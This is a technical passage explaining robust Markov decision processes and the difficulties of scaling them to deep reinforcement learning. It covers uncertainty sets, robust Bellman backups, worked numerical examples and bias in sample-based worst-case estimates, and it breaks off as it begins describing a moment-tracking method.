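# Scaling robust Markov decision process methods to deep reinforcement learning

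## Robust Markov decision processes and why large state spaces break the exact methods

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most of the trials usually take place in a simulator, because a real robot, patient or power grid can tolerate few errors. But no simulator matches the real system exactly. Friction may be slightly off, or demand may follow a different pattern, so a policy that earned high rewards in training can do badly in the real system. A robust Markov decision process represents this mismatch as a set of possible dynamics, and its solution is the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

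Efficient exact algorithms for robust Markov decision processes date from the early 2000s and work on problems small enough to write out as a table of states. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so it can handle far larger problems. Extending the robust algorithms to deep reinforcement learning has been slow, and most of the reasons are visible in the basic equations.

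### The ordinary problem

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a system that moves between states in discrete time steps. In state $s$ a decision-maker picks an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always gives the same action in a given state.

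Rewards arrive over time, so the model needs a rate of exchange between now and later. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. Splitting off the first step gives a recursion, and for the best attainable values $V^*$ this recursion is the Bellman equation:

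$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the worth of taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards.

The right-hand side turns any table of guessed values into a new table. It is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest gap between two tables by the factor $\gamma$. Value iteration applies it repeatedly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, about 44 sweeps cut the initial error to a hundredth, while $\gamma = 0.99$ takes around 460. The limit also yields a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

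### Putting a set in place of the probabilities

All of this presumes that $P$ is correct. In practice someone estimated it from data or built it into a simulator, and the optimal policy can be very sensitive to the errors. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of transition models that might plausibly be the true one. The set usually surrounds a nominal model $\hat{P}$, which is the estimate or the simulator itself. The problem becomes

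$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The robust objective can be pictured as an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model that hurts it most. If the set contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, this pessimism guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, the policy's real expected return is no lower than the worst-case value the solver computed. However, Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that the approach can give up performance in the vast majority of cases for the sake of one very unlikely case. It also protects only against ignorance of the model. The objective within each model is still an average, so a robust policy can still have bad individual runs.

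The problem is intractable for arbitrary uncertainty sets. Even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard when the set is convex, which Grand-Clément proves by using the adversary's choice to encode whether a graph has a cycle through all its vertices. Stationary policies can also be suboptimal. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the system returns to the start. The set contains two models, which differ in which action leads to the reward of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best stationary policy picks an action uniformly at random on every visit and has a return of about 2.37. A policy that picks at random only on the first visit, then uses the result to choose the better action from then on, has a return of about 4.29.

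Rectangularity is the assumption that removes these difficulties. Under state-action rectangularity the set is a product,

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}(s,a),$$

so the adversary chooses the next-state distribution for each state-action pair separately, and no choice restricts any other. The weaker state rectangularity lets the choices for different actions in the same state constrain one another, but still separates the states. The name comes from geometry: a rectangle is the set of points whose two coordinates range freely over their own intervals.

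Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. A robot's unknown mass has one value that affects the transitions in every state, but a rectangular set allows the robot to be heavy in one state and light in the next. In the coin-toss example, an adversary that may pick the model separately for each action can make both actions lead to the state with no reward, so the worst-case value drops to zero. A history-dependent policy then has nothing to learn. The rectangular assumption therefore makes the algorithm simpler but describes the problem rather pessimistically.

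Rectangularity also seems to let the adversary change the model on every visit to the same state, which looks even less realistic when the true dynamics are fixed. This extra freedom does not change the value of a stationary policy. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) shows that an adversary free to change the model does best by making the same choice on every visit, so the policy's value is the same as against an adversary that must keep the model fixed.

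### The robust Bellman operator

With a state-action rectangular set, the adversary's global choice breaks up into one small minimisation per state-action pair. The robust Bellman operator $T$ acts on a table of values $V$ by

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big],$$

or, for action values,

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s') \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

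One application at one state-action pair is a worst-case backup. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, named the minimisation inside it the "inner problem", and the name has stuck. (They work with costs, so in their version the adversary maximises.)

The operator contracts just as the ordinary one does. Take two tables $V$ and $W$ whose entries differ by at most $d$. For any single distribution $p$, the two averages differ by at most $d$, since averaging cannot enlarge the largest gap. The smallest average over $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ therefore also moves by at most $d$, and so does the maximum over actions. Multiplying by the discount factor gives

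$$\|TV - TW\|_\infty \le \gamma \, \|V - W\|_\infty,$$

where the maximum norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry.

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently built the exact theory on this operator. Robust value iteration converges to a unique fixed point, which is the optimal worst-case value. With finitely many states and actions, the policy that picks the maximising action in each state is stationary, deterministic and optimal. Iyengar's version also covers countably infinite state and action sets, where it gives a stationary policy within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Under state rectangularity alone, a stationary optimal policy still exists if the uncertainty set is convex and compact, but it may need to be stochastic.

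An operator that minimises separately in each state contracts for any compact uncertainty set, and Grand-Clément's contraction proof never uses rectangularity. Without rectangularity, however, there may be no single model in the set that attains all these minima. The fixed point is then in general only a lower bound on the true worst-case value, so an algorithm that converges to it may have solved a harsher problem than the original. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty of non-rectangular sets to a lack of contractive Bellman operators, which is compatible with Grand-Clément's proof because the operator that contracts may not give the true worst-case value.

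For small tables, the extra work is modest. When the set for each pair is a ball in relative entropy, a measure of distance between distributions, the inner problem reduces to a one-dimensional bisection search. Nilim and El Ghaoui give its complexity as order $n \log(v_{\max}/\delta)$ for $n$ states, where $v_{\max}$ bounds the values and $\delta$ is the tolerance. Over the whole infinite-horizon computation, robustness multiplies the work by a factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal. If the set is instead a list of $K$ candidate distributions per pair, the factor is $K$. Nilim and El Ghaoui's conclusion that robustness came "at practically no extra computing cost" was fair for tables.

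### One backup by hand

Suppose an action pays a reward of 1 and leads to one of two states, a good one worth 10 and a bad one worth 2, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The nominal model gives the good state a probability of 0.8, and the uncertainty set allows any probability from 0.7 to 0.9.

| | Probability of the good state | Expected next value | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 | 1 + 0.9 × 8.4 = 8.56 |
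| Worst case | 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 | 1 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.84 |

The expected value is linear in the probability, so the minimum is at an end of the interval, and the inner problem only requires checking both ends. The difference of 0.72 is enough to change a decision. A second action that gives a reward of 1 and leads with certainty to a state with value 8 has a backup of 8.2 under both the nominal and robust rules. This action is better than the gamble under the robust rule but worse under the nominal one.

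Such losses also accumulate. If one robust backup lowers each entry of the nominal optimal value table by at most 0.72, the contraction property with $\gamma = 0.9$ bounds the total difference between nominal and robust values by $0.72/(1-0.9) = 7.2$. Widening the interval slightly at each step can therefore greatly reduce long-run value, and the effect grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Learning without a table of probabilities

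Temporal-difference learning estimates values from experience and needs no transition probabilities. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves its estimate a small step $\alpha$ towards a target built from what it has just observed:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \big].$$

A single target is noisy because $s'$ is one random draw, but the method works because the average of many such targets equals the right-hand side of the Bellman recursion for the policy that produced the data. Q-learning does the same for action values with the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ and so estimates the optimal values directly. It also needs much less memory than a stored transition model. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, point out that Q-learning stores one number per state-action pair,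 whereas the model needs one for every combination of state, action and next state.

Ten joint angles and velocities, each divided into 20 bins, give about $10^{13}$ states, which is too many to store even one number for each. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters. In the linear case, $V(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a short vector of features of the state and $w$ holds the weights. The output of a Bellman backup rarely fits this form exactly, so the algorithm projects it onto the nearest function that does, usually by least squares weighted by how often each state appears in the data. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the formula, and gradient descent on the squared temporal-difference error is a rough substitute for the projection.

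Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. They give it parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network, and climb the expected return $J(\theta)$ along its gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A step in this direction shifts probability toward actions with higher values than the alternatives. Since $Q^\pi$ is unknown, most implementations learn it alongside the policy. These are called actor-critic algorithms, where the policy is the actor and the learned value function is the critic. The expectation in the formula is over the states the policy visits under one transition model, which in ordinary training is the simulator.

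### Where the exact method fails

None of these learning methods works unchanged with a worst-case objective. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) described existing robust methods as largely limited to tabular problems, and as mostly dependent on large offline datasets or on a simulator that the learner can query at will.

Exact tabular methods solve one inner minimisation per state-action pair in each sweep, over a known list of next states. With continuous states there is no such list, and a typical simulator returns samples of the next state, not its probabilities. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, made what they believed was the first attempt to scale up robust MDPs. Their method samples a trajectory and fits linear features, but it still solves the inner problem at every visited state, which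 requires a model of the uncertain transitions. They tested it on option pricing, with a price that could only move up or down. The minimisation was then as trivial as in the worked example above, which is a large part of why the method was practical there.

Another problem is that the samples come from the nominal model, whereas the backup requires an average under the worst one. In the worked example, next states drawn from the simulator have an average value of 8.4, and more data will not bring that down to 7.6. Weighting each visit to the good state by 0.7/0.8 and each visit to the bad state by 0.3/0.2 would correct the average, but a learner starts without knowing the nominal probabilities or which state is the bad one. Wang and Zou call this mismatch between models the "off-transition-kernel" setting, by analogy with off-policy learning, where the data come from a different policy from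 the one being evaluated. If the worst model leads to states that the simulator almost never reaches, there are too few samples of those states to reweight.

Function approximation can also make repeated backups diverge. The robust operator contracts in the maximum norm, but least-squares projection is non-expansive in a different norm, so their combination need not contract in any norm.

Finally, the worst-case dynamics depend on the value function, which changes as the policy does. Suppose that learning finds a good way to act in the bad state and its value rises from 2 to 12. The worst-case probability of reaching the other state then jumps from 0.7 to 0.9, the opposite end of the interval. Exact value iteration handles this easily because it recomputes the minimum in every sweep. The backed-up value changes smoothly, since both ends of the interval give almost the same average near the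 crossing point, but the dynamics change abruptly. If an algorithm trains on simulated worst-case trajectories, or computes a policy gradient along them, a small change in the critic can therefore abruptly change its data distribution. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) faces this problem even in the tabular setting. It replaces each observed next state with a substitute drawn from the current worst-case model, and it has to revise how it draws the substitutes whenever the value estimate changes.

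## Choosing a set of possible dynamics that can be searched at scale

The difficulty of the inner problem depends mostly on the shape of the uncertainty set. With a small table of states, a statistician can build the set from data, perhaps as a confidence region, and then solve the resulting minimisation. In large state spaces, researchers tend to pick a set whose worst case they can compute from simulator samples, and then adjust its size. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, for example, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) treat the radius of a ball around the estimated dynamics as a model parameter, and do not claim that the ball contains the true dynamics.

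### The common families

For a given state-action pair, most of the sets in use are balls, which contain every distribution $q$ over next states within a distance $\rho$, the radius, of the nominal distribution $p$. Minimising over $q$ directly would mean searching over whole distributions. For most of the balls in the table below, duality turns this into a maximisation over a single number, the dual variable, and the remaining expectation is under $p$, which is the distribution an ordinary simulator samples from. The formulas for the total-variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL, the relative entropy of the previous section), chi-square and Wasserstein balls follow Huang and colleagues. The formula for R-contamination follows Wang and Zou (2022), *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and the formula for p-norm balls follows Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Natural Actor-Critic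 for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

| Set | Worst-case expected value | What the learner needs | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-contamination: $(1-R)p + Rq$, any $q$ | $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_p V + R \min V$ | Lowest value over all states | Rare jumps to anywhere |
| Total variation: $\tfrac12\sum \lvert q-p\rvert \le \rho$ | $\max_\tau\, \mathbb{E}_p \min(V,\tau) - \rho(\tau - \min V)$ | Lowest value over all states, and $\tau$ for each pair | Some probability moves anywhere |
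| KL: $\sum q\log(q/p) \le \rho$ | $\max_{\eta\ge 0}\, -\eta \log \mathbb{E}_p e^{-V/\eta} - \eta\rho$ | $\eta$ for each pair | Existing outcomes change frequency |
| Chi-square: $\sum (q-p)^2/p \le \rho$ | $\max_\tau\, \tau - \sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_p(\tau-V)_+^2}$ | $\tau$ for each pair | Existing outcomes change frequency |
| p-norm, of order $k$: $\lVert q-p\rVert_k \le \rho$ | $\mathbb{E}_p V - \rho \min_w \lVert V-w\rVert_{k^*}$, with $1/k+1/k^*=1$ | Spread of $V$ over all states | Unstructured shifts in probability |
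| Wasserstein: moving $p$ onto $q$ costs at most $\rho$ | $\max_{\eta\ge 0}\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\min_y[V(y)+\eta\, d(y,z)] - \eta\rho$ | A distance $d$ on states, $\eta$ for each pair, and a search around each sample | The next state shifts |
| Parametric: $p_\psi$ for $\psi\in\Psi$ | $\min_\psi \mathbb{E}_{p_\psi} V$ | A simulator that runs at any chosen $\psi$ | A physical property differs |

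The same radius describes different amounts of uncertainty in different rows. In the worked example of the previous section, the simulator reached a state worth 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise a state worth 2. Lowering 0.8 to 0.7 requires a radius of 0.1 in total variation, 0.0625 in chi-square, about 0.028 in KL, and $R = 0.125$ under contamination. In Wasserstein distance, it requires a radius of 0.1 times the distance between the two states.

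When both sets have size $R$, the total-variation ball contains the contamination set, because mixing in a share $R$ of any distribution moves at most $R$ of the probability. Wang and Zou (2021) called the total-variation set less conservative, which can be true only if its radius is smaller.

### Why large state spaces make the worst case expensive

Under R-contamination, the adversary controls the next state with probability $R$ and chooses the state with the lowest value, even if the system could not reach it from $s$. If the values are stored in a table, the learner can find this state by scanning the table. With a neural network over continuous states, the learner would have to run a non-convex search after every update. The minimum may also lie in a region without training data, where the network's value estimates are unreliable.

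However, finding the optimal policy does not require the search for $\min V$ if $R$ is the same everywhere. The term $\gamma R \min V$ is then the same for every state-action pair, so it acts like a constant added to every reward and does not affect the choice between actions. Dropping it leaves the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, the robust policy is the nominal policy for a discount factor of 0.891. R-contamination therefore requires very little extra computation, but it protects the policy only by discounting future rewards more heavily.

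Total variation also needs the minimum value over all states, and in this case the minimum does affect decisions. The adversary moves probability $\rho$ from the best outcomes to the worst state anywhere. Suppose the worked example has, besides its two original states, a state worth −20 that the simulator never reaches from the current state. With $\rho = 0.1$, adding this state lowers the worst-case expectation from 7.6 to 5.4.

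KL and chi-square balls avoid the global minimum because they only reweight next states that the simulator already produces. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, give the example of actuator failures, which may become more frequent without any new kind of failure appearing. For small radii, the chi-square formula reduces to the mean minus $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations. In the worked example this gives $8.4 - 0.25 \times 3.2 = 7.6$.

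These balls are difficult to use at scale because each state-action pair needs its own dual variable $\eta$. In the KL case, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor proportional to $e^{-V/\eta}$, so the right $\eta$ depends on how widely the next values are spread at that pair. In the worked example it is about 14.8. If the two states were worth 100 and 20, it would be 148. A tabular method can run a one-dimensional search for each pair, but a continuous space has infinitely many pairs, and their optimal $\eta$ changes whenever the value function does. Zhou and colleagues call this prohibitive.

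Because the formula is a maximum over $\eta$, an error in $\eta$ never overestimates the true worst-case value when the expectations are exact. Mandal and colleagues therefore learn a single function that outputs the dual variable $\eta$ for every pair, and accept some approximation error. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) instead solves the inner problem from estimated transition probabilities inside a search tree, and tests this on two small problems, a gambling game and a frozen-lake grid.

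Enlarging the KL ball also has no further effect past a certain radius. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability, the problem becomes planning for the worst possible path. In the worked example, the adversary can choose the bad state with certainty once the radius reaches $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

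If the set of possible dynamics is a p-norm ball, a penalty on the spread of the value function $V$ replaces the search for the worst case. For the 1-norm, the spread is half the gap between the highest and lowest values. For the 2-norm, it is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, and for the maximum norm, it is the sum of absolute deviations from the median. All three depend on $V$ at every state, so a learner that sees only local samples cannot compute them.

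The simple formula also relies on allowing negative entries in $q$. Zhou and colleagues note that this relaxation is harmless if every nominal probability is positive and the radius is small, but a robot can reach only nearby states in one step, so most of its nominal probabilities are zero. A worse problem is that the relaxed set can't change the optimal policy unless the radius varies between state-action pairs, because a uniform radius gives every pair the same penalty.

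Wasserstein balls use the geometry of the state space, so they can represent a robot landing slightly to the left of where the simulator put it, even if the simulator never produces that exact state. The learner has to search near each sampled next state for a state $y$ with a low value. It also needs a sensible distance function, and Euclidean distance depends on the units used for angles and velocities.

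The standard version limits only the average displacement, so it still allows a small probability of a long jump. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) covers higher-order distances, which penalise long jumps more heavily. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method that takes the lowest value within a fixed distance of each sample, but its guarantee covers only tabular planning.

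To address these obstacles, Zhou and colleagues designed two sets of possible dynamics to make computation easy. One is based on drawing several next states at a time, and the other on an integral probability metric, a distance defined by a class of test functions.

Parametric sets correspond most closely to what engineers know, such as a range for mass or friction. Their worst case has no general formula, so the learner must search over $\psi$ by running the simulator at different settings. With ten settings per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten give $10^{10}$, so larger problems need a learned adversary. Hybrids also exist, such as the set in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (2024), which is a KL ball restricted to the dynamics that a given parametric model can represent.

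### The trap of deterministic simulators

Many physics simulators are deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and the nominal distribution has a single outcome. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that any ball that excludes new outcomes then contains only the nominal distribution, whatever its radius. Even with a KL radius of 100, a correctly run robust algorithm could therefore return the ordinary policy.

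The usual KL sets bound $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, which is infinite if $q$ includes an outcome that $p$ rules out, so they exclude such outcomes. Bounding the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, allows them. Around a deterministic transition, bounding the reverse by $\rho$ gives exactly the R-contamination set with $R = 1 - e^{-\rho}$. Total-variation and Wasserstein balls also allow such outcomes.

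Adding noise to the simulator makes the usual KL ball non-trivial, but the robustness it provides then depends on the noise level. Suppose the next state is a scalar with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variance stays the same, a KL ball of radius $\rho$ lets the adversary shift the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore halves the largest possible shift, even though $\rho$ is unchanged.

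Zhou and colleagues faced this problem in MuJoCo, a deterministic physics simulator whose walking and running tasks are standard benchmarks. For their sampling-based set, they added uniform noise between −0.005 and 0.005 to the actions. They tested the policies under much larger changes, such as raising a leg joint's stiffness from 0 to as much as 50, and rewards fell more slowly than with PPO, a standard non-robust algorithm. But such stiff joints almost certainly produce forces that the action noise cannot, so those dynamics were probably outside the set, and the worst-case guarantee does not explain the added robustness.

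### One unknown parameter or a new one at every step

An engineer who says that a drone's payload weighs between 1 and 3 kg usually means that it has one unknown weight for the whole flight. The matching objective is

$$\min_{\psi\in\Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,p_\psi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A robust Bellman backup instead minimises over $\psi$ separately at each state, as rectangularity allows. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* that the main deep robust algorithms use parametric sets but still choose the parameter independently at each step.

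Letting the adversary choose the dynamics separately at each step can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a drone's route has a climb and a windy stretch. A heavy payload adds a penalty of 4 on the climb and none in the wind, while a light payload does the reverse. Either payload gives a total penalty of 4, but an adversary that switches payloads along the route can raise the total to 8. A detour with a penalty of 5 then looks better, although it is worse for either payload the drone could actually carry.

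Iyengar's result on changing models does not remove this gap, because it concerns repeated visits to the same state, not different payloads in different states.

Keeping the parameter fixed is more realistic, but the resulting set is non-rectangular and therefore harder to handle. A learner can still run whole episodes at several parameter values and compare the returns, and a policy with memory can infer the payload from how the drone responds. Grand-Clément also covers compromises, including "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" sets, which limit how many states may deviate from the nominal model. Zouitine and colleagues reported in 2024 that there was a policy-gradient method with convergence guarantees for non-rectangular sets, but no practical deep algorithm.

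### Limiting how fast the dynamics may change

Zouitine and colleagues' own proposal lies between the two extremes. The parameter may change during an episode, but only by a limited amount per step:

$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L.$$

Limiting the parameter's change per step to at most $L$ suits gradual changes such as wear in a rod or traffic building up in a town. At $L = 0$ the parameter is fixed, and if $L$ is as large as the whole range, the adversary can choose any value in the range at every step.

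The parameters available next now depend on the current one, so the state alone no longer determines the worst-case value. Zouitine and colleagues therefore add $\psi$ to the state and let the adversary choose a small change $b$:

$$(Tv)(s,\psi) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_{\psi+b}(s,a)}\, v(s',\psi+b)\Big].$$

This operator is a contraction, so exact iteration converges. But it requires the policy to observe $\psi$, and real robots can rarely observe parameters such as their own friction coefficients. A second version gives the policy the previous state and action as clues to $\psi$, and a third gives it only the current state. Neither of these versions has the same convergence guarantee.

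For these two versions, Zouitine and colleagues prove only that the worst-case return changes by a bounded amount per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the change in transition probabilities by 9,900. If the probabilities change by 0.001 per step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the total change exceeds the largest possible return of 100 after about ten steps.

Zouitine and colleagues trained policies on five MuJoCo tasks, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. They limited parameter changes to $L = 0.001$ per step, so crossing a parameter's full range takes at least 1,000 steps. Scores in the table below are scaled so that 0 is the score of TD3, a standard deep algorithm trained only on the nominal simulator, and 1 is the score of M2TD3, a robust version with no limit on parameter changes. Domain randomisation trains on randomly drawn parameters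 and optimises the average return.

| Method | Worst slow change | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 with the limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| M2TD3, policy sees $\psi$ | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| M2TD3 with the limit, policy sees $\psi$ | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The limit on changes accounts for most of the improvement in the first column. Giving the policy the parameters without the limit raises the score only from 1.00 to 1.39. Ordinary M2TD3 does worse than domain randomisation against slow changes, which supports the view that its unrestricted adversary makes it too cautious.

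The gain disappears for the worst fixed parameters, where the scores of 1.02 and 1.00 are indistinguishable given standard deviations of 0.68 and 1.01. On that test, the limit's effect also varied widely by task, raising the score from 1.00 to 1.49 for the simulated cheetah but lowering it to −0.06 for the four-legged ant, which is no better than training without any robustness.

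## Estimating the worst-case next-state value from samples

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, each with probability 0.5, and the uncertainty set is a chi-square ball of radius 0.04. Moving probability $d$ from the better state to the worse one gives a chi-square divergence of $d^2/0.5 + d^2/0.5 = 4d^2$, so the adversary can move at most 0.1. The worst-case mean is therefore 0.4 × 10 = 4.

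A learner that does not know these probabilities has to work from samples. The obvious approach is a plug-in estimate, which treats the observed next states as the whole nominal distribution and solves the inner problem around them. With only one observed state, the adversary has nothing to reweight, so the estimate is just the value of that state, 0 or 10. It averages 5, which is the nominal value rather than the worst-case value. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the one-sample robust target is identical to the ordinary Q-learning target, whatever the radius. A program with this mistake would run without errors and learn the ordinary policy. The previous section described the same problem for deterministic simulators, but here sampling causes it even though the dynamics are random.

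Sampling more next states from the same state-action pair reduces the error. If a share $\hat p$ of the sampled states are good, the plug-in estimate is $10\hat p - 2\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Its average over possible samples is as follows.

| Successors per pair | Average plug-in estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 4.19 |
| 8 | 4.07 |
| Exact worst case | 4.00 |

The average error is always upward, because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. This makes the method less cautious than intended. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.07 in every backup can leave the learned values about 7 too high.

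### Where the square root comes from

The scalar dual of the chi-square backup takes only a few lines to derive. Write the adversary's distribution as $q = wp$, where the weights $w(s') \ge 0$ average 1 under $p$. The chi-square distance is then $\mathbb{E}_p(w-1)^2 = \mathbb{E}_p w^2 - 1$, so the constraint is $\mathbb{E}_p w^2 \le 1+\rho$. For any number $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q V = \tau - \mathbb{E}_p[w(\tau - V)] \;\ge\; \tau - \mathbb{E}_p[w(\tau-V)_+] \;\ge\; \tau - \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p(\tau-V)_+^2}.$$

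The first inequality comes from dropping the states worth more than $\tau$, and the second is Cauchy–Schwarz. Every $\tau$ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. The bound is exact at the best $\tau$, where the weights are proportional to $(\tau - V)_+$.

In the example, the best $\tau$ is 30. The two squared gaps are 900 and 400, their mean is 650, and the backup is $30 - \sqrt{1.04 \times 650} = 30 - 26 = 4$. The weights are proportional to the gaps, 30 and 20, which changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. The dual variable $\tau$ lies far outside the range of the values. For small radii it is $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations above the mean, so a network whose output is capped at the largest possible value could not represent it.

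One observed successor gives an unbiased estimate of the 650, since it yields 900 or 400 with equal probability. But their square roots, 30 and 20, average 25, while the square root of 650 is about 25.5. The one-sample estimate therefore averages about 4.5 even with the correct $\tau$. Choosing a new best $\tau$ for every sample adds the other half of the error and raises the average to 5.

The KL dual has the same defect, with a logarithm in place of the root. The total-variation dual has neither a root nor a logarithm, and for a fixed $\tau$ and a known lowest value, one sampled successor is enough to estimate it.

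### Drawing several successors

Zhou and colleagues make a virtue of the small sample. Their double-sampling operator draws $m$ successors, lets the adversary reweight those $m$ states, and averages the result. They then define the uncertainty set as whatever set has this average as its worst case, so the estimate is unbiased by construction. With $m = 2$ the target is

$$r + \gamma\Big[\tfrac12\big(V(s_1') + V(s_2')\big) - \delta\,|V(s_1') - V(s_2')|\Big],$$

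where $\delta$ is how far the adversary can shift each sample's weight from one half.

In the example, the two successors agree half the time and differ by 10 otherwise, so the average is $5 - 5\delta$. A chi-square radius of 0.04 on the two samples corresponds to $\delta = 0.1$. The average is then 4.5, the same as the plug-in estimate. To reach 4, the user has to set $\delta = 0.2$.

That match does not hold for other distributions. If a disaster has nominal probability 0.01, the chi-square ball of radius 0.04 lets the adversary raise that probability to about 0.03, but double sampling with $\delta = 0.2$ raises it only to about 0.014. Even at the maximum, $\delta = 0.5$, the probability stays just under 0.02, because most pairs of samples contain no disaster. The two-sample set is therefore a poor choice for guarding against rare failures.

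The operator also needs a simulator that can return to a given state and step again. MuJoCo allows this, but a log of real-world data does not.

Multilevel Monte Carlo keeps the original chi-square or KL ball and removes the bias by using batches of random size. Liang and colleagues describe the version that Liu and colleagues applied to robust Q-learning in 2022. The learner draws a level $N$, which equals $n$ with probability $p_n = h(1-h)^n$, and draws $2^{N+1}$ successors of the same state-action pair. It computes the plug-in estimate on the whole batch and subtracts the average of the plug-in estimates on the two halves. It then divides this difference by $p_N$ and adds the value of one successor.

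The table above shows why this works. The expected difference is 4.50 − 5.00 = −0.50 at level 0, −0.31 at level 1 and −0.12 at level 2, and the differences over all levels sum to −1. Dividing by $p_N$ cancels the probability of drawing each level, so the estimate averages 5 − 1 = 4.

The method occasionally needs an enormous batch of samples. With $h = 0.6$, an update needs six successors on average, but about one update in a million needs 65,536 or more, all from a single state-action pair. At $h \le 0.5$ the expected number is infinite. In this example, raising $h$ to 0.75 or above instead makes the estimate's variance infinite, because the estimate divides by the probabilities of the rare levels, which become tiny. When Liang and colleagues ran the method on a small grid world, its estimates converged slowly and stayed well away from the true robust value.

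### Tracking moments on several time scales

Liang and colleagues' own method needs only one successor per step. It keeps running averages of the two moments that appear in the dual and its gradient, so that it can take the root of an average and avoid averaging roots. With $c = \sqrt{1+\rho}$, each new transition triggers four updates for the visited pair:

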